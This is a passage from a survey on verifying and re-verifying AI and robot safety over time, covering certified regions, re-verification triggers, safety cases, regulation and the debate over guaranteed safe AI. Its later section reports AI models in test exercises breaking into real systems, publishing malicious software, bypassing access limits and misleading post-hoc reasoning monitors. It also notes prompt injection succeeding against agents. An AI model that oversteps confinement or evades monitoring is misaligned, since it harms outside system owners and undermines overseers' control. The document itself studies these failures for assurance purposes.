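The third remedy is to leave the network out of the proof and rely on a shield or a Simplex decision module to filter its actions. Retraining then changes only which actions reach the filter, so the guarantee needs no new proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate over the states the machine could soon reach, without access to the controller.

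However, Anisimov and colleagues warn that a filter may hide forgetting instead of preventing it. Suppose the filter has to intervene on one trip in 1,000 before an update and on one in ten afterwards. While the filter works, the robot looks as safe as before. But if a dirty sensor makes one intervention in 100 fail, collisions rise from one in 100,000 trips to one in 1,000. The maker should therefore count interventions after every update, even if nobody gets hurt.

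The guarantee also requires the filter to stay fixed. If the filter uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and the maker retrains that network, the guarantee no longer applies. Even with a fixed filter, a controller that can no longer find safe routes after further training may propose so many unsafe actions, which the filter blocks, that the robot hardly moves.

### World models that agents learn and verify

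A filter can block unsafe actions only if it has a model of what they will do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) points out that existing methods for verification during learning either assume an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. It proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings and verify it as they go. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

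| Part of the proposal | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from a formal specification | Translations from logic into rewards, including some that agents can learn from efficiently | Agents that generate their own rewards this way |
| Verification during learning | Methods for small problems with recorded data, and theorems for deep learning | Practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions |
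| A measure of the model's reliability | Cautious error estimates, often for fixed data | Certificates that adapt as the agent collects data |
| New models for unfamiliar situations | Language models and verification programs as separate tools | A loop in which a language model writes a world model and a verifier corrects it |

Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that learns in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, although forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. *Safe policy improvement*, an existing method, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts an update only if it is an improvement under all of them. If the robot has taken the shortcut 20 times without an accident, an accident rate of nearly 14 per cent is still consistent with that record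 at 95 per cent confidence, so the method would reject an update that relies on the shortcut being safe.

This caution helps when the data are scarce, but not when they are out of date. After 10,000 safe trips, all the remaining models may predict that the shortcut is safe, but they may be wrong if the forklift drivers have since learned that the robot gives way. Delgrange also expects practical difficulties. A language model may write inconsistent programs, verification may be too slow for repeated corrections, and errors in the model or specification may build up.

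### When the others learn as well

Certified regions help most when the old dangers remain and the system has to learn something more. But when other agents learn, they can remove an old danger and create the opposite one.

Suppose people keep right at a narrow spot on the pavement, and the maker marks passing on the left as unsafe there. The certified region then contains only policies that pass on the right or wait. Later, a new cycle lane leads people to keep left. The robot now needs to pass on the left, but whenever training moves its weights toward doing so, the software moves them back into the certified region. The certificate is still correct about people who keep right, but it now prevents the robot from learning the safe response to people who keep left.

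For a series of tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep only the weights that lie in every task's region. Here, that rules out passing on either side, so the robot can only wait. Each new habit can shrink the permitted region further but never enlarge it. The robot could keep both responses if it knew which habit it was facing. In Frozen Lake, the program's input included a label for the current lake, but the robot has no such label for a pedestrian's habit.

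Dropping the old constraint is also risky, because earlier opponents may come back. A Go program that forgot how to answer the cyclic attack while learning to answer the gift attack would lose to anyone still using the cyclic attack.

It helps to know in advance what the system will have to learn. In one of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests, a network learned to recognise some handwritten digits and then had to learn others. With an ordinary region, its accuracy on the new digits was 20 per cent. When the researchers used a sample of those digits to decide which weights should keep room to change, accuracy reached 73 per cent. Their best result without such a sample was 39 per cent, and a maker would have to work without one for any habit that pedestrians haven't formed yet.

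Calculating a new region isn't always possible either, because SafeAdapt has to start from a safe policy and stops if the current one is unsafe. If pedestrians' new habits have made the robot's policy dangerous, someone must first find and verify a safe policy outside the old region. Until then, the robot depends on its fallback.

The maker can avoid much of this conflict by basing the region on the passive-safety rule instead of people's habits. That rule limits the robot's speed near people whichever side they prefer, so the robot can learn which side to pass on and relearn it when the habit changes. But the robot must then slow down near everyone, including people who have reliably stepped aside for it.

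## What should trigger a new verification?

A maker who can recalculate margins, retrain a controller and verify it again still has to decide when to do so. A *re-verification trigger* is an event or measurement that obliges someone to check a guarantee again. Agreeing on triggers in advance helps because a check costs money and may lead to a recall, which gives a company under pressure reasons to delay it.

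### Five kinds of trigger

A *change to the system* is the easiest trigger to act on, because the delivery robot's maker knows about its own software updates and can check them before installing them. But it learns of a supplier's change, such as new camera firmware, only if the supplier reports it. Small updates can also add up without triggering a check. If the maker re-verifies only updates that lengthen the stopping distance by more than 5 centimetres, ten unchecked updates of 4 centimetres each add 40 centimetres. An opponent who changes only their own behaviour doesn't set off this trigger, because the robot's software stays the same.

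A *change in the conditions of use* occurs when the robot starts to work in a new district, after dark or with heavier loads. The operator usually plans such a change and can announce it beforehand. Unplanned changes, such as restaurants gradually overloading the robot, are discovered later. A thief can also exploit conditions that are already permitted, by ordering a meal to the darkest street where the robot may deliver.

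A *measured change in others' behaviour*, such as a rise in the share of pedestrians who move faster than 1.5 m/s, could trigger a new verification. Usually only the company that runs the fleet has the data, so a regulator depends on the company to report it. A statistical alarm may need from about 14 trips to more than 100,000 to detect a change, depending on its size. An opponent can avoid setting off the alarm by changing its behaviour slowly or in a way that nobody measures.

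Victims, police and journalists can observe an *incident or near miss*, but by then somebody has been harmed or has narrowly escaped harm. When harm is rare, incidents are also slow to reveal a change. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day and injures one person per 100,000 trips causes an injury every 100 days on average. If pedestrians' new habits triple the risk, the average wait for the next injury is still about 33 days. Near misses are more common, but they help only if somebody records them. An opponent can also cause harm that never enters the records. For example, a company that refunds every missing meal without asking questions may not notice that thefts have increased.

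*Elapsed time* is the only trigger that works even if nobody has noticed anything. A regulator can enforce it without access to company data. A change that happens at a random moment goes unchecked for half the interval between checks, on average. An opponent who knows the schedule can start just after one check and go unchecked until the next.

If people change their habits while the same robot drives on the same streets, rules about updates and conditions of use don't trigger a new verification. Only a measurement of the new habits, an incident, or a scheduled date can trigger one.

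### Which claims to reopen

Checking everything after every trigger would be wasteful. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can show what to check. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions for each. Part of the delivery robot's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² | Brake tests | A mechanic replaces worn parts |
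| The sensors detect everyone within ten metres | Test drives | The light resembles that in the tests |
| A clearance of 3.03 metres is enough at 2 m/s | Passive-safety proof | Nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s |

If joggers start using the pavement, the maker has to reopen the claim about clearance and the main claim that depends on it. The brake tests remain valid. If the robot starts working on winter evenings, the maker has to reopen the claim about the sensors instead.

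*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which software follows these links. Engineers label each claim with the condition a monitor should check, the lowest acceptable confidence score and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence. If an assumption fails or the score drops below that minimum, the software reopens the claim. An impact analysis then sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers decide whether each invalid or uncertain claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, and set priorities by cost and importance to safety.

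Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. It slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold and stops if it exceeds a higher one. They used one verification program for logical properties, such as whether each radiation reading leads to the right speed, and another for probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

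The two kinds of result can go out of date separately. If high radiation turns out to be more common than the model assumed, engineers have to recalculate the chance of completing a patrol, but the proof that the robot stops at a critical reading still holds because it doesn't depend on how often such readings occur.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of the framework that works before deployment. Whenever an engineer saves the file that lists the probabilistic properties, a plug-in reruns the verification and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still add the labels by hand. The monitors that would reopen claims are future work, so the framework does not yet respond to changes in the facility itself.

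*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for managing AI systems in use. Many proposed monitors, audit logs or automatic checks, but few connected what a monitor detects to the people responsible and to the evidence a regulator would want. The paper also notes that a model can get worse when its data change, while standard measures such as processor and memory use stay normal.

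Even a complete set of links covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the safety case never mentions that people might open the food compartment, no claim reopens when they start doing so.

### Turning experience into new failure estimates

A single failure rarely refutes a claim about probabilities, so engineers need a way to update the estimate behind it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for learned components such as pedestrian detectors. They divide the operating conditions into situations, for example clear weather in daytime or fog at dusk, and count successes and failures separately in each. In their main test, the estimated success rate after r successes in n attempts was

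(r + 1) / (n + 2)

and the uncertainty was 2/(n + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50 per cent and the uncertainty is 1, the highest possible value. As the data accumulate, the uncertainty falls towards zero.

The researchers applied this to an image-recognition program and a public collection of driving images:

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
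|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but doesn't show the poor result in fog. An engineer who sees the separate figures could forbid driving in fog at dawn and dusk, or collect more data in those conditions first. If the software cannot determine which situation it is in, it splits each result between the possible situations by probability. When it assigns 80 per cent to fog and 20 per cent to clear weather, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 in clear weather.

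This is especially useful when the conditions of use change. Suppose that 95 per cent of the people a robot meets appear in clear daylight and 5 per cent in fog at dawn or dusk. With the rates in the table, the detector would find 63 per cent of them overall. If a new breakfast service raises the share in fog to 30 per cent, the figure would fall to 53 per cent. The maker can calculate this before the service starts, without new tests.

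Like the frequencies that AgentGuard counts for AI agents, these estimates respond slowly to a change *within* a situation, and the more evidence the maker has collected for a claim, the later this trigger comes. Suppose that pedestrians in clear daylight start to step out from between parked cars, where the detector finds only 30 per cent of them. After 500 such pedestrians, the estimate for clear daylight has fallen only from 65 to 61 per cent, and it takes about 4,250 in total to bring it halfway to 30. In fog, with only 22 earlier observations, 500 new ones would bring the estimate to about 30 per cent.

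Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and never gives old observations less weight. They leave such discounting to future work. The method also does not account for situations that nobody defined, including hostile ones.

Finding the pedestrians the program missed is harder on a street than in the test, where people had already marked every pedestrian in the images. On a street, the maker needs a second sensor or a later review of the recordings. If the second sensor overlooks the same people, the estimate will be too optimistic.

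### When a local check is enough

Companies update software often, so it matters how much of the safety case engineers must recheck after each update. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. They argue that engineers may not have to re-verify the whole system after updating one component. A local check is enough if it shows the new version keeps the same contract with the components around it, much as in contract refinement.

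The check has to cover the meaning of the data as well as their format. Suppose the robot's detector used to pass on uncertain detections with a wide error margin, and a new version drops them. The planning software still receives data in the correct format, but its safety proof assumed that the data would include everyone who might be there.

Some updates change the information that components pass to each other. For example, a new detector might report a group of people as one object. Claims about clearance, speed and the number of people nearby could then all fail, because each relied on a separate position for every person. Zheng and colleagues call this a changed abstraction boundary and warn that it may invalidate several claims.

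They also distinguish a change in the data from a danger. Suppose tests showed that the detector was reliable whenever its confidence score was above 0.8, and the maker set a monitor to that value. If people start to carry large umbrellas, the robot may still be safe, but the old tests no longer justify 0.8. The maker has to repeat those tests even though no proof has failed.

Zheng and colleagues advise against merging proofs, test results and field observations into one confidence score, because each kind of evidence has its own strength and limits. The framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, however, reopens a claim when such a score falls too low. A score is easy to monitor automatically, but an engineer can't tell from a drop from 0.97 to 0.94 which assumption to examine. The score is therefore better suited to prompting a review than to deciding whether the claim still holds. The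 agenda lists rules for how evidence ages as research still to be done.

A local check also doesn't cover effects outside the machine. An update can satisfy every contract between the robot's components and still make the robot brake later and harder, which pedestrians will notice. Such an update should trigger a new verification of every claim that relies on recordings of how people behaved around the old version.

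### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for AI software that its maker improves every few months. US law therefore lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes changes before they happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective.

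The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely impact. According to the December 2024 edition, which has the same title, the plan should list a limited number of specific changes and state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data or a fixed period. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest one. Comparing it with the original catches a series of small updates that each stay below a threshold. If a version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install that version.

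The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs significantly from the plan probably needs a new application, and the FDA can seize the device if the manufacturer ignores the plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too.

These rules deal mainly with changes to the device. Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and over several years doctors stop looking carefully at the unmarked areas. The program detects as many tumours as before, but patients no longer get a second careful check of those areas. The manufacturer hasn't changed the program, so the plan requires no new application. A trigger based on drift in the data wouldn't help either, because the X-rays look the same.

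In the 2024 edition, the FDA does ask how manufacturers will keep their data relevant as clinical practice and patient populations change. It also expects them to monitor adverse events and performance. A manufacturer could therefore measure how doctors use the program and verify it again when that use changes, but the FDA doesn't specifically ask for this in the guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they reach the market.

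### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the law, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count. The FDA applies a similar principle.

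Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A change in other people's behaviour is not a modification of the system, so it does not require a new assessment. It can still matter, because the provider has a separate duty to monitor the system throughout its lifetime. The provider must collect performance data, evaluate whether the system still complies and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

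Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and applicants begin to use AI tools that have learned what it ranks highly. The software has not changed, but an applicant's rank now depends more on their choice of tool than on their skills. The provider may have to detect this and correct the software. However, the law largely lets the provider decide what to measure, so the new behaviour triggers action only if the monitoring plan covers it.

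### Automated vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, links triggers to claims more directly. It calls for a safety case with *safety performance indicators*, each of which sets a threshold on a measurement for a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, it contradicts the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

An indicator can measure other people's behaviour. For example, a maker could record how often drivers cut in closer than the safety case assumes, and reopen the claim about following distance when the rate passes a limit. Of the rules compared here, UL 4600 comes closest to treating a change in others' behaviour as a trigger in its own right. But the maker chooses the indicators, and may not choose any that measure others' behaviour.

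UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, relies more on incidents. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents involving the system, deal with any safety gaps they find and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. If drivers gradually learn to force their way in front of automated cars, these duties may take effect only after the habit has led to a collision or near miss.

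### How often to check

Any of these rules can miss a change in other agents' behaviour, so a maker also needs regular checks. More frequent checks shorten the periods in which nobody knows whether the guarantee still holds, but they cost more money and produce more false alarms.

Suppose it costs the robot's maker €10,000 to check whether pedestrians' behaviour has changed. One check in twenty wrongly reports a change and leads to an unnecessary re-verification costing €200,000, so false alarms add an average of €10,000 to each check, for a total of €20,000. Pedestrians' behaviour changes enough to invalidate the guarantee at random times, on average once every 100 weeks. Each week of operation with an invalid guarantee causes €10,000 of expected harm. A check always detects a real change, and the maker then restores the guarantee immediately.

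| Weeks between checks | Weekly cost of checks and false alarms | Share of time with an invalid guarantee | Weekly cost including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €4,000 | 2% | about €4,250 |
| 10 | €2,000 | 5% | about €2,480 |
| 20 | €1,000 | 9% | about €1,940 |
| 40 | €500 | 18% | about €2,260 |
| 80 | €250 | 31% | about €3,370 |

A check roughly every 20 weeks is cheapest. The table leaves out the cost of re-verification after real changes, which would lengthen the best interval by only about three weeks. As long as changes are much rarer than checks, the best interval is approximately

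√(2 × cost of a check × average time between changes / weekly harm)

Because of the square root, the maker should check only about twice as often if pedestrians' behavior changes four times as often. Fewer false alarms also make frequent checks more worthwhile. Eliminating them would shorten the best interval from about 20 weeks to 14.

Even with the cheapest schedule, the guarantee is invalid 9 per cent of the time without anyone knowing. A certified collision risk of 1 per cent per trip applies only to the other 91 per cent. A regulator who finds this unacceptable can demand more frequent checks, but checking every 5 weeks instead of every 20 costs an extra €3,000 a week and still leaves the guarantee invalid 2 per cent of the time.

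The calculation also assumes that changes come at random. An opponent who waits for each check to end before changing its behaviour can exploit an invalid guarantee until the next check. Surprise checks with the same average interval don't shorten this period on average, but they make it harder for the opponent to return to normal behaviour just before a check.

Periodic checking isn't worthwhile if the surroundings change too fast. If pedestrians invalidated the guarantee every week on average, each check would cost €20,000 and provide about one week of validity, worth €10,000. The maker would do better to spend the money on a worst-case guarantee.

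## What follows for the assurance of general-purpose AI?

The maker of a delivery robot knows roughly what to check: walking speeds, brakes, sensors and the habits of people on one pavement. The maker of a general-purpose AI model, such as a language model used for anything from translation to programming, has no such list. Whether the engineers' methods work for such a model depends on four conditions. Worst-case guarantees and contracts need a bounded set of behaviours for the other agents. Monitors and re-verification triggers need assumptions that somebody can observe. A Simplex architecture and a vehicle that renews its proof at every planning step both need a safe fallback. Drift bounds and most conformal methods need the other agents' reactions to be smooth enough to bound.

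Whether a model meets these conditions depends on what it can do and whom it interacts with, so the same model can meet most of them in one job and hardly any in another.

### An agent with three commands

Suppose the company that runs the delivery robots lets a language model handle complaints about missing meals. The model can look up the logged-in customer's order, refund it once for up to €20, or pass the case to an employee. It replies by choosing from a list of prepared messages. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits and blocks any refund that would take the day's total above €2,000.

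The company can prove that the agent never refunds more than €2,000 a day. The proof holds whatever customers write and whatever the model does in response, because every refund has to pass the same check. As with a shield, the proof also still holds if the model is retrained or replaced with another supplier's. The ledger shows every refund, and an employee can take over if something looks wrong.

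Customers may change their behaviour abruptly. If somebody posts on a forum that the agent accepts every complaint, the share of false claims could jump from 2 to 40 per cent in an evening. A drift bound would then be useless, but the €2,000 limit would still hold.

This guarantee makes the system less useful. False claims may use up the budget by noon, and honest customers then have to wait for an employee. The company has also given up free-form replies, because a model that wrote its own messages might insult a customer or promise a year of free meals, and a limit on refunds wouldn't prevent either.

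The proof covers only a small set of commands, as with the driving system SanDRA, so it is no harder for a general-purpose model than for a simple one.

### The same model on the open internet

Suppose the company gives the model a web browser, an email account and a payment card, and asks it to find a cheaper battery supplier and arrange a trial. The other agents now include suppliers, website owners, fraudsters and other companies' AI agents. They reach the model mainly through text, and no limit on text constrains them the way a top speed constrains a pedestrian.

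Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that language models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from other text they read. In one benchmark they review, planted text misled an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in about a quarter of cases. A newer model may do better, but a lower rate would cover only the attacks known at the time of the test, and attackers can read about the defences and adapt.

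Many of the assumptions are also hard to observe. A monitor like AgentGuard can count how often the agent takes each kind of step, but it can't verify whether a supplier exists or whether a website's owner has agreed to what the agent is doing. Stopping is also a weaker fallback for such an agent than for a robot. An agent that stops halfway may already have paid a deposit or sent an email it can't take back.

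| Method | Agent with three commands | Agent on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Drift bound | Fails if customers switch together | Fails, and nobody can measure δ |
| Worst-case guarantee | Works for the total refunded | Works only for actions that outside software can block |
| Contracts | Work between the company's own programs | Cover only those who sign |
| Monitor and fallback | Work, because every command can wait for a check | Work only for actions the company can delay or undo |
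| Proof renewed at every step | Works, because the remaining budget is always known | Lacks a model of what strangers might do next |
| Conformal margins | Can estimate false claims until customers learn | Lack past encounters that resemble future ones |
| Certified weight region | Unnecessary, because the limits are outside the model | Impractical, because nobody can list all the dangerous situations |
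| Re-verification triggers | New commands, unusual refunds, fixed dates | Updates, incidents and fixed dates, but most outside changes go unmeasured |

Some guarantees remain even on the open internet. If the bank limits the card to €500, the agent can't spend more, whatever it reads. The company can also hold every email for an hour or require an employee to approve every order. These measures make the agent more like the one with three commands, and each removes some of the speed or freedom that made the browser useful. None of them limits the harm the agent could do to other people's systems without spending money or sending an email.

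### When the closed environment was open

A guarantee for a confined agent assumes that the confinement works. In 2026 this assumption failed in safety tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity exercises that require a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and one published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One outside partner had built all the exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic.

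OpenAI disclosed a similar case. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a testing partner found that OpenAI's models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

Detection was slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. But a test machine's internet access is one of the easiest assumptions to monitor, since a program can try to open an outside page before each run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now looks for unexpected internet access while a test is running and can block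 the next action.

The assessment also shows how a monitor can fail together with the system it watches. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

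Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which existing restrictions didn't hold. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around limits on access to data and on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. But a proof that assumes such restrictions can't be bypassed would not apply to the system in use.

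Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like the open internet, where many customers will use the model.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in advanced AI, so they want developers to provide quantitative guarantees. Testers may overlook a serious fault, and somebody could plant a fault that is extremely hard to find without knowing what sets it off. Testers also assume that the inputs in use will resemble those in the test. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create new situations, so designers should assume that the inputs will change.

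Anthropic ran a simulated version of its most serious incident and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30 per cent, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can tell from this how often the newer models would do the same to a real system.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory over trial and error, but the comparison leaves out agents that study a system to find its weak points.

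Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the software engineer Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and he expects that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. In his example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous would require a model of how any possible sequence might affect a human body. He also points out that someone who receives an AI system with a proof would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to know that the proof still applied.

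Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can over-approximate, meaning it can include more possible outcomes than could really occur. This makes a proof possible with incomplete knowledge, but the system then has to avoid any action that could cause harm according to the model. A DNA synthesis machine might be limited to sequences that biologists already know to be harmless, which would make it useless for much research. This trade-off between provable safety and usefulness is the same as the one between the robot's clearance and its speed.

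A separate problem is that a specification can omit a harm or go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They concede that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, but point to theoretical proposals for both, to definitions of harm for particular settings, and to the option of using several specifications at once. They also think that society should ideally decide by collective deliberation which risks are acceptable. Using several specifications helps if at least one of them excludes each kind of harm, but they can all omit the same one, as the robot's maker omitted theft from the food compartment. And if a new privacy law restricts what the complaints agent may look up, the old proof remains correct but doesn't show that the agent complies with the new law.

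The third criticism is that today's models are far too large for the verifiers that can handle a few thousand neurons. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro reply that a powerful AI can search for a proof and a small, trusted program can check it, so people don't need to find the proof themselves or understand the AI that found it. This reply has become stronger as AI systems have become better at writing formal proofs. But it doesn't help with the first two criticisms, because a proof checker accepts whatever world model and specification it is given.

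The complaints agent avoids all three problems. Its world model is a ledger, its specification is a spending limit, and its verifier does not inspect the model's weights. A world model for the agent that looks for battery suppliers would have to cover how strangers respond to an email. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much valuable work an AI can do through an interface narrow enough to model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding an attempt to find out through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to produce guarantees for AI in particular fields, such as running an electricity grid.

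### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Where no proof covers the whole system, developers can write a safety case that combines proofs, tests and operating rules. Anthropic (2025) made an argument of this kind in a pilot risk report, arguing that its Summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers only one generation of models, and it excludes threats in which people intentionally do harm, so it addresses only part of what other agents might do.

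In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose a system for keeping such arguments up to date. It borrows two tools from the car industry: a safety argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and the safety performance indicator from the UL 4600 standard. They demonstrate it on a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

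Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a well-protected network because it solved none of 50 realistic exercises. The developer sets an indicator that reopens the claim if any version of the model solves one. Six months later, customers connect the model to a new set of programming tools, and it solves three when retested. The software marks the claim as out of date, along with every claim that depends on it, and someone has to decide whether to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

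This is much faster than rereading a long document, but the software responds only to the data it receives. If nobody repeats the exercises with the new tools, the indicator stays at zero and the claim appears valid. Even the original result was weak evidence, because zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### What safety engineers object to

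*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far, mainly for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer who only tests a finished model has much less evidence that it is safe, even if the tests find nothing wrong.

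They also found a template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. This makes a safety case hard to update, because without a written explanation of why a test result supports a claim, nobody can tell which changes would undermine that support.

Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known critic of safety cases for AI, thinks that writing them encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They share part of his concern, because safety engineers have long warned of "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

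The four incidents support the York critique, since Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They also show why the remedy is harder to apply to AI than to engines. Anthropic searched its training records to find out why one model tended to dismiss evidence that its surroundings were real, and found no single cause. An engineer can often trace a crack in a turbine blade to a choice of alloy, but an AI developer can record every decision in training and still be unable to explain why the model behaves as it does. Such records still let the developer test what a change does. In this case, extra alignment training reduced the model's tendency to dismiss the evidence.

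York's own proposal is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025. The argument should weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect technical claims with social ones, and follow established safety practice. It starts from a whole system in a particular setting and treats the model as one part of that system.

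For the delivery company, this would mean one safety case for the complaints agent and another for the agent with the browser, even though both use the same model. That fits the transfer test well. But a developer who sells a model to thousands of companies doesn't know most of the settings in which it will be used. The developer and each company would need something like an assume-guarantee contract, in which the developer states what the model has been shown to do and under which conditions, and the company shows that its own setting meets those conditions.

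### When developers have to reassess a model

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. For models that could pose risks to society as a whole, it requires a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. A developer that signs the Code must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification.

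The Code's examples of triggers for reassessment include changes to the model, such as further training or new tools. They also include material changes in how people use the model, serious incidents involving similar models, and discoveries that cast doubt on the old tests. Product rules for medical devices and high-risk AI mostly lack triggers like these last three. If users find a new way to misuse another company's model, a developer may have to reassess its own unchanged model.

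The Code also requires developers to update the report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. This saves work, but it removes the fixed date when the model stays the same and other agents slowly change around it, which is the one case where only a fixed date would help. Developers must still respond to new information, but somebody first has to notice the change.

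Developers' own policies combine similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in the conditions under which customers use an existing model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Reports on a fixed schedule can catch changes in other people's behaviour if the writers look for them.

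### What changes in six months

Six months is a short interval between bridge inspections, but AI capabilities change a great deal in that time. The research organisation METR measures them by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

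| Time between assessments | Growth in time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for another six months, that figure would rise to about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

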